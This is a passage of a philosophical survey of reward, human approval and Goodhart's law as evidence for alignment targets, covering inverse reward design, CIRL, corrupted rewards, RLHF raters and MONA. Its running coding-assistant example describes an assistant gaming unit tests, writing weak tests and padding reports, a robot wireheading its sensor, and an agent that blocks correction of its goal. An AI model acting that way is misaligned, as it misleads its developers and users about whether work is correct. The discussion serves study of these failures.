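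Butlin tests any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. There is some reason to think it would be. A high-reward life would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering, and it would also contain good relationships if high social reward takes real friendships. Knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing, but progress in learning may itself be rewarding, in which case the life would include some of both.

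He also gives three reasons for pessimism. First, organisms generate their reward signals internally, which suggests that brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. Second, it is unclear how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one spent in a machine that simulates experiences. Third, people seem to learn values through several systems, so there may be no single human reward function, or no such function at all.

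Butlin's test presupposes that human reward could turn out to be a bad target. It judges a high-reward life by whether it is good, which would be impossible if reward defined what is good for us.

### Reward as an observation

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the fullest statement of the evidential view in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk from May 2026. The talk starts from a puzzle about what plays the part of reward in humans and animals. It should be simple enough for an innate signal, so that learning can start, but it should also be what the creature is ultimately trying to achieve.

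Existing accounts of reward have trouble explaining either what we value or how we came to value it. If reward is the innate response to food, sex and harm, then science and love are only means of getting more of that response, and the ideal life consists of pressing a button that triggers it. If reward is the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish, it is hard to explain how we acquired them, because learning a goal seems to require already having one. On the evidential view, the innate signals are evidence about a separate quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and pursues. The mind estimates basic value from these signals much as it estimates an object's distance from the image on the retina.

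The formal version adds an unobserved parameter $\theta$ that fixes basic value. If the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and ends up in $s'$, the basic value of that step is $u_\theta(s, a, s')$. The agent never observes $\theta$. It receives an observation $o$, which may be a reward signal, with a probability that depends on $\theta$, and it revises its beliefs $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P(o \mid s, a, s', \theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

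The beliefs converge to the true value of $\theta$ if the model is well specified and the evidence isn't systematically misleading. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value.

An agent doesn't have to calculate with Bayes' rule to learn in this way. In *temporal-difference learning*, it keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much value to expect from each situation and corrects the estimate by the difference between what it expected and what it found:

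$$\delta = [\,r + V(s')\,] - V(s)$$

A mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese, for which $r = 1$. If it expected nothing, $\delta$ is 1 and the estimate for the sound goes up. de Font-Reaulx puts the observation $o$ in place of $r$ and states a condition under which the estimates still converge on true basic value, at least when the agent stores a separate estimate for every situation. The signal must be unbiased:

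$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s, a, s'\,] = u_{\theta}(s, a, s')$$

The reward may be too high on one occasion and too low on another, but it has to be right on average for every kind of step.

The condition fails when, for example, basic value depends on how healthy a food is but the signal depends on how sweet it is. Suppose a salad has a basic value of 0.8 and a cake 0.1, but their sweetness produces signals averaging 0.2 and 0.9. An agent that learns from these signals will come to prefer cake, and more meals will only bring its estimates closer to the incorrect values of 0.2 and 0.9.

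Unit tests have this kind of bias, but it isn't always harmful. If correct fixes pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 20%, the average rewards are 0.95 and 0.20 instead of the true values of 1 and 0, yet fixing the bug still earns a higher reward. The bias is dangerous when a particular wrong fix always passes, such as code that recognises the three test invoices. Its average reward is 1, higher than that of a correct fix, even if wrong fixes rarely pass overall.

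The evidential view has a good answer to wireheading. If an agent forged its own reward signal, it would only produce misleading evidence about what it cares about. An agent that knows it has done this can discount the signal, as we discount an optical illusion once we know how it works. Reflection can also change the agent's estimates without any new reward. In one example from the talk, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less before taking a bite.

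This does not yet solve the alignment problem. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value need not be something real, as long as it plays the right part in the agent's mind. For example, a man named Kurt could optimise for holiness whether or not holiness exists. By the same reasoning, an artificial agent could refuse to wirehead and still pursue something its designers never wanted. To prevent this, the designers would have to make sure that $\theta$ stood for their own standard.

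We also cannot assume that training by reward produces an agent of this kind. The usual algorithms make rewarded behaviour more probable without requiring the system to represent $\theta$. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is best understood as a cause that shapes how the system comes to think. Even if the coding assistant does not represent $\theta$, the developer can still treat reward as evidence by asking how likely a fix is to be right given that it passed the tests.

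### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose she knows from experience that 70% of the assistant's fixes are right. Right fixes pass the tests 95% of the time, and wrong fixes pass 20% of the time. If a fix passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.7}{0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.20 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.665}{0.725} \approx 0.92$$

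Now suppose that the assistant has learned to pass the tests whether or not it has fixed the bug, so that wrong fixes pass 90% of the time:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.665}{0.665 + 0.90 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.665}{0.935} \approx 0.71$$

The pass has raised the probability that the fix is right by barely one percentage point, because right and wrong fixes now pass at nearly the same rate.

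Meanwhile the average reward has risen from 0.725 to 0.935. This would look like a marked improvement on a chart of training progress, although the share of right fixes is still 70%. If the developer doesn't know what the assistant has learned, she'll keep using the 20% figure and believe that a passing fix has a 92% chance of being right.

More tests won't necessarily help her. If she runs three sets of tests, each with the same two pass rates, and treats the results as independent, three passes will raise her estimate to more than 99%. But if the assistant has prepared for all three in the same way, it will pass all of them or fail all of them, and the correct figure may still be about 71%.

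The whole calculation depends on the pass rates for right and wrong fixes. These rates are her *observation model*, her account of how the signal depends on the truth.

### Inferring the goal from what people do

Two methods developed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build evidential reasoning into the AI system itself. In *inverse reward design* (2017), the system treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about the reward they really had in mind. It assumes that they chose something that would work well in the environments they were thinking of. If $\tilde r$ is the reward they wrote and $r^*$ is the true one, then

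$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\,\beta\, V_{r^*}(\pi_{\tilde r})}$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the behaviour that the written reward would lead to in those environments, $V_{r^*}$ is the true reward that behaviour would earn there, and $\beta$ is how reliably designers choose a good written reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $r^*$.

Suppose the developers had in mind only projects with locked test files, where passing the tests always required a working program. In those projects, the goals "pass the tests" and "make the program work" are achieved by the same actions, so the developers would have been equally likely to write the test reward whichever goal they cared about. When the assistant works on a project with editable test files, the written reward therefore gives it no reason to think that editing them is acceptable, and the assistant has grounds to leave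 them alone or ask.

The weak point is the assumption that designers choose the reward deliberately. Developers sometimes copy a reward from an older project or make a mistake. A system that treated the mistyped $95 as deliberate would have to look for a strange preference to explain it. The true reward must also be among the candidates the system considers, or no amount of evidence will identify it.

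*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (2016) does without a fixed written reward. It describes a game between a human and a robot who share one reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the situation and on what each of them does. Only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot has to learn it from her actions:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

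Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the human generally shouldn't do the task as she would alone, because other actions may teach the robot more. For example, a user might correct an invoice by half a cent, which hardly matters to her accounts, to show the assistant which way to round.

This too depends on an observation model, $P(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, of how people with different wishes behave. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that systematically misreads one of its supervisor's actions as a wish to stay where they are, and so overrates that situation. Our user might leave the assistant's long comments in her files because she is busy, and the assistant might conclude that she likes them. As it grows more confident in the mistake, it has less reason to check with her.

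Such models are hard to get right. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), cited by Abel and colleagues, found that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not only on its latest action. The same reward may therefore mean "well done" early in training and "no worse than usual" later.

### When the reward channel is corrupt

Everitt and colleagues ask how well a system can do if it has no trustworthy observation model to begin with. They distinguish the true reward $\dot R(s)$ of a situation from the observed reward $\hat R(s)$, and connect the two by a corruption function $C$:

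$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The function $C_s$ covers software bugs, faulty sensors, badly chosen rewards and wireheading. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. When the robot is in the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1.

Their central result is that, if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no strategy does well in the worst case. This is because any world with true rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$ and the corruption exactly hides the change. The system observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over 100 steps in one world, it earns $100 - G$ in the other.

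Suppose the best possible policy would earn 90 in either world and the worst would earn 10. A system that earns 60 in the first world falls short of the best by 30, but in the mirror world it earns 40 and falls short by 50. No policy can keep both shortfalls below 40, which is half the largest possible shortfall, 80. The theorem generalizes this result to show that every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy.

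The robot might suspect that the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead, but its rewards are also consistent with the shower's reward being genuine and the one for cakes being corrupt.

One may object that we already know a good deal about how sensors and tests go wrong. Everitt and colleagues agree that some such knowledge is needed, and they assume that certain situations are safe from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Even under these assumptions, and in environments chosen to be easy, systems that use Bayesian reasoning to allow for the corruption can do almost as badly as possible. Richer information helps more. If the corruption comes from systematic sensor errors, feedback that doesn't pass through the faulty sensor can sometimes remove the problem entirely. Everitt and colleagues therefore rate learning from stories about human values, and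 learning from a supervisor's occasional careful evaluations, as safer than cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The developer of the coding assistant can apply the same idea to her unit tests. She can't tell from the pass rate alone whether wrong fixes pass 20% or 90% of the time, because a higher pass rate could equally mean that the assistant has got better at fixing bugs. But she can check 100 passing fixes by hand, using invoices the assistant has never seen and a machine it can't alter. About eight should be wrong if her old observation model still holds and wrong fixes pass 20% of the time, and about 29 if the assistant has learned to pass the tests whether or not its fixes are right, so that wrong ones pass 90% of the time.

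## What human approval can stand for

A developer who checks 100 fixes by hand treats her own judgment as better evidence than the unit tests. Much alignment training relies on similar judgments, usually from hired raters who say which of two answers is better or whether an answer is harmful. A rater's approval can indicate several different things, even when nobody is trying to win it.

### Three roles for a rater

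Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs that raters might be doing. (RLHF is the usual abbreviation of reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

- *Extension*: raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a rating has no reason not to overrule it.
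- *Evidence*: raters tell the designers something they didn't know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or it may be what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. A designer who ignored such ratings would be as irrational as someone who ignored a good witness.
- *Authority*: raters have the standing to decide. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is wrong, much as a vote binds the members of a committee who lost it.

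Coyne argues that a single person paid to compare chatbot answers has no authority over an AI company, but that a group of such raters can acquire it if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to accept their decisions. Such a group would be a kind of "mini-legislature". One objection is that the designers hire the raters, write their instructions and decide how to count their answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies that then make decisions independently of them. This reply holds only if the raters really are independent of the company. If the company can quietly repeat the vote with new raters whenever it dislikes the result, it has kept the authority for itself.

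### One rating of "harmful"

Suppose our user asks the coding assistant to add a line to overdue invoices warning customers that she will tell their employers about the debt, and the assistant adds it. Three of five raters then judge this output harmful. How the developers should interpret that result depends on why they consulted the raters.

| Purpose of the rating | Who should rate | How to look for errors | How to treat disagreement |
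|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare ratings with the designers' own | As noise; take the majority |
| Give evidence about harm itself | People who know about such harm, for example debt advisers | See whether informed raters agree | Usually as noise; take the majority |
| Give evidence about the community's view | A representative sample | Check the sample, since agreement proves little | As part of the finding; keep the percentages |
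| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Check that the procedure was fair | By a fair voting rule |

If the raters are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can read the line themselves, decide that it is harmless and mark the three raters as mistaken. If the raters are giving evidence about harm, the designers can't dismiss the majority's view just because they disagree with it. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time, and who err independently, will produce a correct majority about 84% of the time. That figure falls if they share a misconception, for example if none of them knows that people lose jobs over such calls.

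If the question is what the community thinks, about 60% of people consider the line harmful, though the margin of error is large because the sample is so small. Nobody in the minority has made a mistake, and a label that just reads "harmful" leaves out their view. If the raters have authority to decide, their vote settles that the assistant shouldn't write the line. The designers may think the raters chose badly, but they can't dismiss the result merely because they would have voted the other way.

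The verdict therefore helps to make the standard only under authority. Under extension, the standard is what the designers want, whether or not a rater guesses it. The community's view may be the standard for what counts as offensive, but five people's answers are only a sample of that view. Even authority has limits, because Coyne requires the verdict to express a reasonable view of harmfulness. A panel can decide how much risk to customers is acceptable, but its vote doesn't affect how many customers would lose their jobs.

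Some of these roles can be combined. Evidence and authority can support each other, as in a jury's verdict, which we obey both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. Extension cannot be combined with authority, because raters whom the designers picked for agreeing with them have no independent standing. It can be combined with evidence only when the designers want raters to track a fact or the community's opinion.

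Developers often mix the roles they give raters without saying so. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This treats raters as an extension of the designers' judgement. But the researchers also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that would be sensitive for different groups, which would matter more for raters who give evidence. They told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", so raters had to guess whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or that of people around them. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree. Researchers at Anthropic, by contrast, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. A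 high harmlessness score from one group would therefore not mean the same as a high score from the other.

The confusion can also mislead the public. A company may announce that ordinary people decided how its model behaves, while keeping the power to choose those people and overrule them. The raters then seem to share responsibility for any harm, although they never had enough power to deserve blame.

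Coyne recommends that developers split ratings into separate questions and decide what role the ratings play in each, according to what sets the standard. Ratings of whether a dosage is right should serve as evidence. The designers can choose the model's tone. In his view, ratings of whether the model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election should carry authority. There is a fact about who won, but deciding whether to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

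The same separation would help with the thumbs-up in our example. The user's approval is enough to settle the colour of her own invoices, without a representative sample of other people, but it is only evidence about the totals and the report. Because she gives one click for all three, the developer can't tell which of them she had in mind.

### Whether raters have a preference to report

All of these roles assume that a rater's answer reflects a judgement. Survey researchers have doubted this for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, given months apart, were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

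Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same happens when people rate AI outputs. They distinguish non-attitudes from *constructed preferences*, which people assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate". Ratings can also reflect a measurement fault, such as when a rater misreads the task. The remaining ratings express genuine preferences, which should stay roughly the same over time and under different wordings.

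The paper looks for inconsistency in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful various requests are. Software picked out pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and a pair counted as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are included, since it rises to 55% in an appendix that counts many more pairs at the same level of similarity.

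The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could be seen as balanced or evasive.

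These proportions describe only cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are empty. Some of the inconsistencies may also be reasonable, since PRISM's participants often saw several answers side by side and might have scored a plain greeting lower next to a warmer one.

The test on PluriHarms is harder to explain away. Among 281 pairs of scores for requests that differed only in wording, 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to essentially the same request in different technical terms. However, the test used only three pairs of requests, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

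Inconsistency matters most if it pushes the overall verdict in one direction. To find out, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm and computed an inconsistency ratio for each rater $a$ and theme $t$:

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

Suppose a rater's scores on privacy requests have a variance of 300, and random sets of her scores have an average variance of 600. The ratio is 300/600, or 0.5, which suggests she treats privacy requests as belonging together. A ratio near 1 would mean her scores on privacy requests vary about as much as random sets of her scores. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and her average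 harm score was −0.65.

The researchers then simulated small panels of five raters, like those developers often use, and labeled a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips this label for 18.6% of requests.

The headline figure of 18.6% may combine two comparisons. The appendix gives 17 flips when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 requests, while all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the figure does combine the two, dropping the inconsistent raters changes fewer than 18.6% of the labels. The filter also removes half of the raters, although the discussion of the result describes it as removing "only the most inconsistent".

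A more basic difficulty is that requests within a theme differ in seriousness. A rater who gives 20 to a minor breach of privacy and 95 to a serious one has a larger spread than a rater who gives both 95, and her ratio may be higher because she sees a difference that the other misses. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since someone who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary.

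So the filter doesn't show which labels are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether using it would produce a better reward model. How a developer should use it depends on the raters' role. If they are giving evidence about harm and their inconsistency reflects error, she should give the inconsistent raters less weight. If they are exercising authority, dropping the inconsistent raters excludes the more lenient half of the panel from the decision.

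One reply is that better statistics can account for this variation. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of settings, she has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the same 75% could come from someone who has no preference and tends to pick whichever answer comes first. Asking the rater again with the order reversed would separate the two cases, but this check isn't possible with a dataset that records only one answer per question.

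Repeating questions to check that raters are consistent is not very expensive. If 10,000 ratings cost 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. But the check would miss some faults. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass, and the average of their scores will measure neither quality. This is a failure of construct validity, and detecting it requires asking raters what they took the word to mean.

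### Judging by the standards of a role

Raters may not need a personal preference to judge an output. A dog show judge can pick the best terrier by the standards for terriers even if she prefers spaniels. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that ratings of AI outputs are mostly judgements of this sort, about whether something is good *of its kind*. A rater who says which of two responses better follows the user's instructions is applying a norm for assistants, not revealing which response would make her own life go better. A machine can learn an approximation of that norm from such answers.

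On this account, developers often say they align a model with human preferences when they are in fact training it to meet standards of helpfulness or harmlessness that the raters had in mind. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise describes a tendency to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, so that a machine that matches the preferences seems to have the values too.

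The distinction affects what we can infer from a majority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* imagines a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted short stories. Their answers are decent evidence of what they would enjoy but poor evidence of whether the model ought to do it, because the survey didn't cover the writers' rights. A larger survey would only give a more precise estimate of how many users would enjoy it.

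The majority is unreliable even when raters are asked the right question. If most raters fail to notice some form of abuse against a minority, a reward model that learns from them will rate such abuse as harmless. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving more weight to the people an output is most likely to hurt, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just.

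If preferences aren't the target, we need to know what the standards of the role are. For a general-purpose assistant, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to her, respects her values even when they conflict with her latest request, and refuses to harm others on her behalf. This ideal is a better standard than preference in the overdue invoices example, because a good assistant might refuse to write the threat to tell employers even though the user plainly wants it.

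But people disagree about what a good assistant would do, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* leaves the details for society to settle by agreement. One kind of human approval, people's acceptance of a norm, may therefore help to make that norm the standard for assistants, as Coyne's authority model describes. A rater's verdict on a particular output is still a fallible judgement about whether the output meets the standard. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, a representative group of people chooses written principles and a language model applies them to outputs. If the group has authority, its choice of principles is part of the standard, but the language model can still apply them wrongly.

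### Doing without an ideal

According to Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, raters can judge outputs well before anybody has worked out what a fully just or good AI system would be like. In political philosophy, *ideal theory* tries to describe a perfectly just society before recommending reforms, while *non-ideal theory* starts from present injustices and tries to reduce them. Pattison argues that training on human feedback is non-ideal in this sense, because raters say which of two outputs is less harmful, developers patch failures as they appear, and company policies mostly list things to avoid.

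Pattison sees the lack of fixed principles as a strength, though critics see it as a defect. He takes two reasons from the debate about justice. One is the *second-best* argument, that moving closer to an ideal in one respect can make things worse. In a perfect society people might have nothing to hide, but abolishing privacy now would not make ours more just. Similarly, a perfectly just lender would have no need to consider race, but removing race from a lending model's data doesn't end discrimination, because postcodes and names carry much of the same information. Removing it can also prevent developers from detecting the discrimination.

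According to the *redundancy* argument, if we choose the ideal because it best realises certain basic values, we can use those values to compare the available options directly, and the ideal adds nothing. For example, we can tell that a total of $90 is better than one of $95 for a customer who owes $90 without picturing the perfect invoicing program.

In the abstract of a later version, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison claims that this gives preference-based alignment a robust normative foundation. The argument shows that developers can improve a system without a complete theory of justice, but not that approval is what makes a change an improvement. Pattison's evidence for progress is that models do less manifest harm. This is evidence only if we can recognise harm by something other than the ratings that trained the model, since otherwise "the model has improved" would just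 mean that it gets better ratings.

Comparisons show only which of two answers is better, so a series of them can steadily move a system away from its worst outputs and still leave every remaining output below the standard. In Pattison's account, approval is best understood as a good procedure for improving a system, and the standard comes from the harms that people are trying to reduce.

### Approving actions instead of outcomes

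Some proposals give approval a larger part, by having the system choose whatever its overseer would approve of. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_H(s, a)\,\big]$$

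Here $s$ is the situation and $R_H(s, a)$ is the rating that the overseer $H$ would give action $a$ after careful consideration. A goal-directed agent would instead pick the action that leads to the best outcome according to a goal its designers had written down.

The main argument for this design is that mistakes in a written goal are hard to correct. An agent whose goal is to make the totals match a faulty test has a reason to stop anyone from changing the test. An approval-directed agent would predict that the overseer would disapprove of blocking the correction, so it would let her make it. The formula also gives the agent no reason to trick her into a good rating, because tricking her is itself an action she would rate badly if she fully understood it.

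The agent has to predict how the overseer would rate an action "if she considered it at length", but it learns from the ratings she actually gives, many of them in a hurry. If it learns to predict the hurried ratings instead, it will choose actions that look good at a glance. Another objection is that an overseer can approve of a good action only if she recognises it as good. A chess player who made only the moves her coach approved of could hardly play better than the coach can judge. Christiano answers that the overseer can use AI assistants to help her evaluate actions, and so approve of plans that she couldn't have assessed alone. The reliability of her approval then depends partly on the assistants' honesty.

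In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind put a related idea into reinforcement learning. They called it MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm credits an early action with the rewards that come later. MONA removes those later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement of how good the action is as a step towards the goal:

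$$\text{ordinary: } r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r_1 + A(s_1, a_1)$$

The overseer considers where an action is likely to lead when she gives her approval, $A(s_1, a_1)$, but nothing that happens after the action affects how strongly the training algorithm reinforces it.

In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote unit tests and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA largely prevented this. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose the model's code passes weak tests 95% of the time and thorough tests 60% of the time. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and there is no discount, the expected reward is 0.95 for writing weak tests and 0.60 for writing thorough ones, so ordinary training favours weak tests. Under MONA, the overseer reads and scores the tests before anyone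 runs the code. If she gives the thorough tests 0.9 and the weak ones 0.3, training favours the thorough tests.

The method depends on her giving those ratings for the right reasons. If she waits to see whether the code passes and then approves of whatever led to a pass, her approval restores the incentive to write weak tests. If she can't tell that a test is weak, MONA will reinforce it. MONA is meant to stop a system from learning a multi-step scheme that no overseer would endorse, but it doesn't prevent a single action that fools her. It may also fail to reward a good strategy because the early steps look pointless to the overseer, whereas ordinary training could reward that strategy for its result.

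Approval in MONA is a forecast. When the overseer rates a set of tests at 0.9, she is predicting that they will help produce a working program, but the program may still be broken. MONA makes approval safer to train on, but that doesn't make approval a criterion of alignment.

### What an informed person would approve

The user approved of the wrong totals because she had misread them. To remove the causes of such mistakes in actual approval, we might say that a fix is right when she *would* approve of it if she knew every relevant fact and had thought about it carefully.

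Roderick Firth gave this idea its classic form in moral philosophy in 1952. On his account, to call an act right is to say that an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them all vividly, has no personal stake, is free of passions that would favour one party, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. If Firth is correct, this observer's approval, unlike a real person's thumbs-up, is a constitutive criterion, meaning that it is part of what makes the act right.

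The difficulty lies in saying what "proper" means:

1. Actual approval can be mistaken, so only approval under ideal conditions could define the standard.
2. Either we can describe the ideal conditions without relying on the standard, or we can't.
3. If we can, nothing guarantees that approval under those conditions will be approval of the right things.
4. If we can't, we need to know the standard already in order to say whose approval defines it.

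A user who knows all the facts about her invoices, including exactly what each customer owes, might still approve of a program that overcharges them, because she wants the money. We could also require her to be impartial, but we would have to say between whom, since she could treat all her customers alike and overcharge every one of them. If we then require her to be fair to her customers, we have to know what fairness requires before we can say what she would approve of, so we can no longer use her approval to explain what fairness requires.

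Firth would say that the list should stop before fairness. An observer with no stake in the business would have no motive to approve of overcharging, and Firth's conditions use no moral terms, so the definition isn't circular. But in 1955 Richard Brandt pointed out that two people could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently, for example because they grew up in different cultures. If one ideal observer approves of an act and another doesn't, the definition either gives no answer or makes rightness relative to the observer. We could add a condition to exclude one of them, but to choose it we would have to decide which of them was right.

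Another reply is to compare rightness to colour. Plausibly, a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. This account can still be useful even though we decide what counts as normal light partly by how colours look in it, because once we have settled on daylight, we can describe it in physical terms. Similarly, we might describe good conditions for judging by listing and ruling out conditions under which people judge badly, such as haste, fatigue, ignorance and bribery.

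This works well for the totals, because we can check independently, with a calculator, that people who hurry make more mistakes. It works less well when people disagree about what counts as a distortion. One person thinks that anger clouds our judgement of an injustice, and another thinks that someone who feels no anger has failed to see the injustice. We have no similar independent check on which of them is in the better condition to judge, so the colour analogy doesn't resolve the dilemma for the moral part of the standard.

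A more modest reply is to stop defining alignment by perfectly informed approval and keep only the advice to seek better-informed approval. Even without that definition, we can know that approval after running the program is better evidence than approval after reading the report. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* finds it far from clear how anyone could put the ideal observer into practice, and turns to the norms of particular roles partly for this reason. The modest version also gives developers something to measure. They could ask a user for her verdict immediately and again after she has tried the program on twenty new invoices. If she withdraws 30 of 100 approvals, they have learned how far to trust the quick ones. Her later verdicts could still be wrong.

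### When approval depends on the system

Idealised approval also assumes that there is something definite the user would approve of. More information often brings out what a person wanted all along, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people's values also change for reasons other than learning facts. Their values drift, they deliberately take up new ways of life, or they get used to bad circumstances and stop wanting anything better. The later preferences need not be more informed than the earlier ones, so asking what the user would want if she knew more doesn't tell us which preferences to follow.

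The philosopher L. A. Paul is known for her work on such changes, especially on experiences like becoming a parent, which may change what we care about and whose value to us we can't know until we have them. She raised a question about human feedback after a talk at Yale by Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. Christian had described an early experiment in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.

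People who discussed her question drew two worries from it. One is that many policies could satisfy the raters in every situation they have seen and still behave differently in other situations, so the raters' approval doesn't by itself extend to cases unlike those they approved. A robot's backflip is a favourable case because people know one when they see it, and we can't assume the same of whatever a more capable system might do. This doesn't mean that such a system would probably do harm, since that depends on which of the many policies the training produces.

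The other worry is that some choices have no right answer for the system to find. Being unsure which of three options is right is different from having three acceptable options, one of which becomes right when somebody picks it. A system that treats every choice as the first kind will look for a preference the person doesn't have, and may decide in a way she would object to.

Developers can train the system to ask when it is unsure, but this helps only if it can tell when it should be unsure. Ordinary ratings of finished outputs give it little practice at that.

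Suppose our user has never thought about whether to round the tax on each line of an invoice or only on the total, and both methods are legal. If the assistant asks her, she can choose, and her answer makes one method the right one for her business. If the assistant picks a method without asking, she may get used to it and give a thumbs-up to every later invoice. Her approval is sincere, and she isn't mistaken about the facts, but it isn't evidence that the assistant found out what she wanted, because she came to want that method only after the assistant had chosen it.

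## How a signal and its standard come apart under optimisation

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people select by it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed a similar pattern in British monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

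In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four ways in which this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- *Regressional*: the signal differs from the standard by some error, so choosing the highest signal also tends to choose a large error.
- *Extremal*: the signal tracks the standard in the usual range but not at the extremes that optimisation reaches.
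- *Causal*: the signal and the standard go together without one producing the other, so raising the signal leaves the standard where it was.
- *Adversarial*: someone who gains from a high signal games it.

A single feature, such as the length of a report, can fail as a signal in all four ways. Suppose a grading model has learned that longer closing reports tend to come with better fixes. Some reports are long only by chance. Two pages may be better than two lines, but forty pages are worse than either. Careful programmers write long reports because they have more to explain, but padding a report doesn't make a programmer more careful. An assistant that had worked out that the grader rewards length could also pad its reports to raise its score.

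### The best of a hundred samples

The regressional kind is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each fix has a quality $Q$, and the grading model makes an error $E$ that is independent of $Q$. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signal is their sum, $S = Q + E$. The assistant writes 100 fixes, and the user sees the one with the highest signal.

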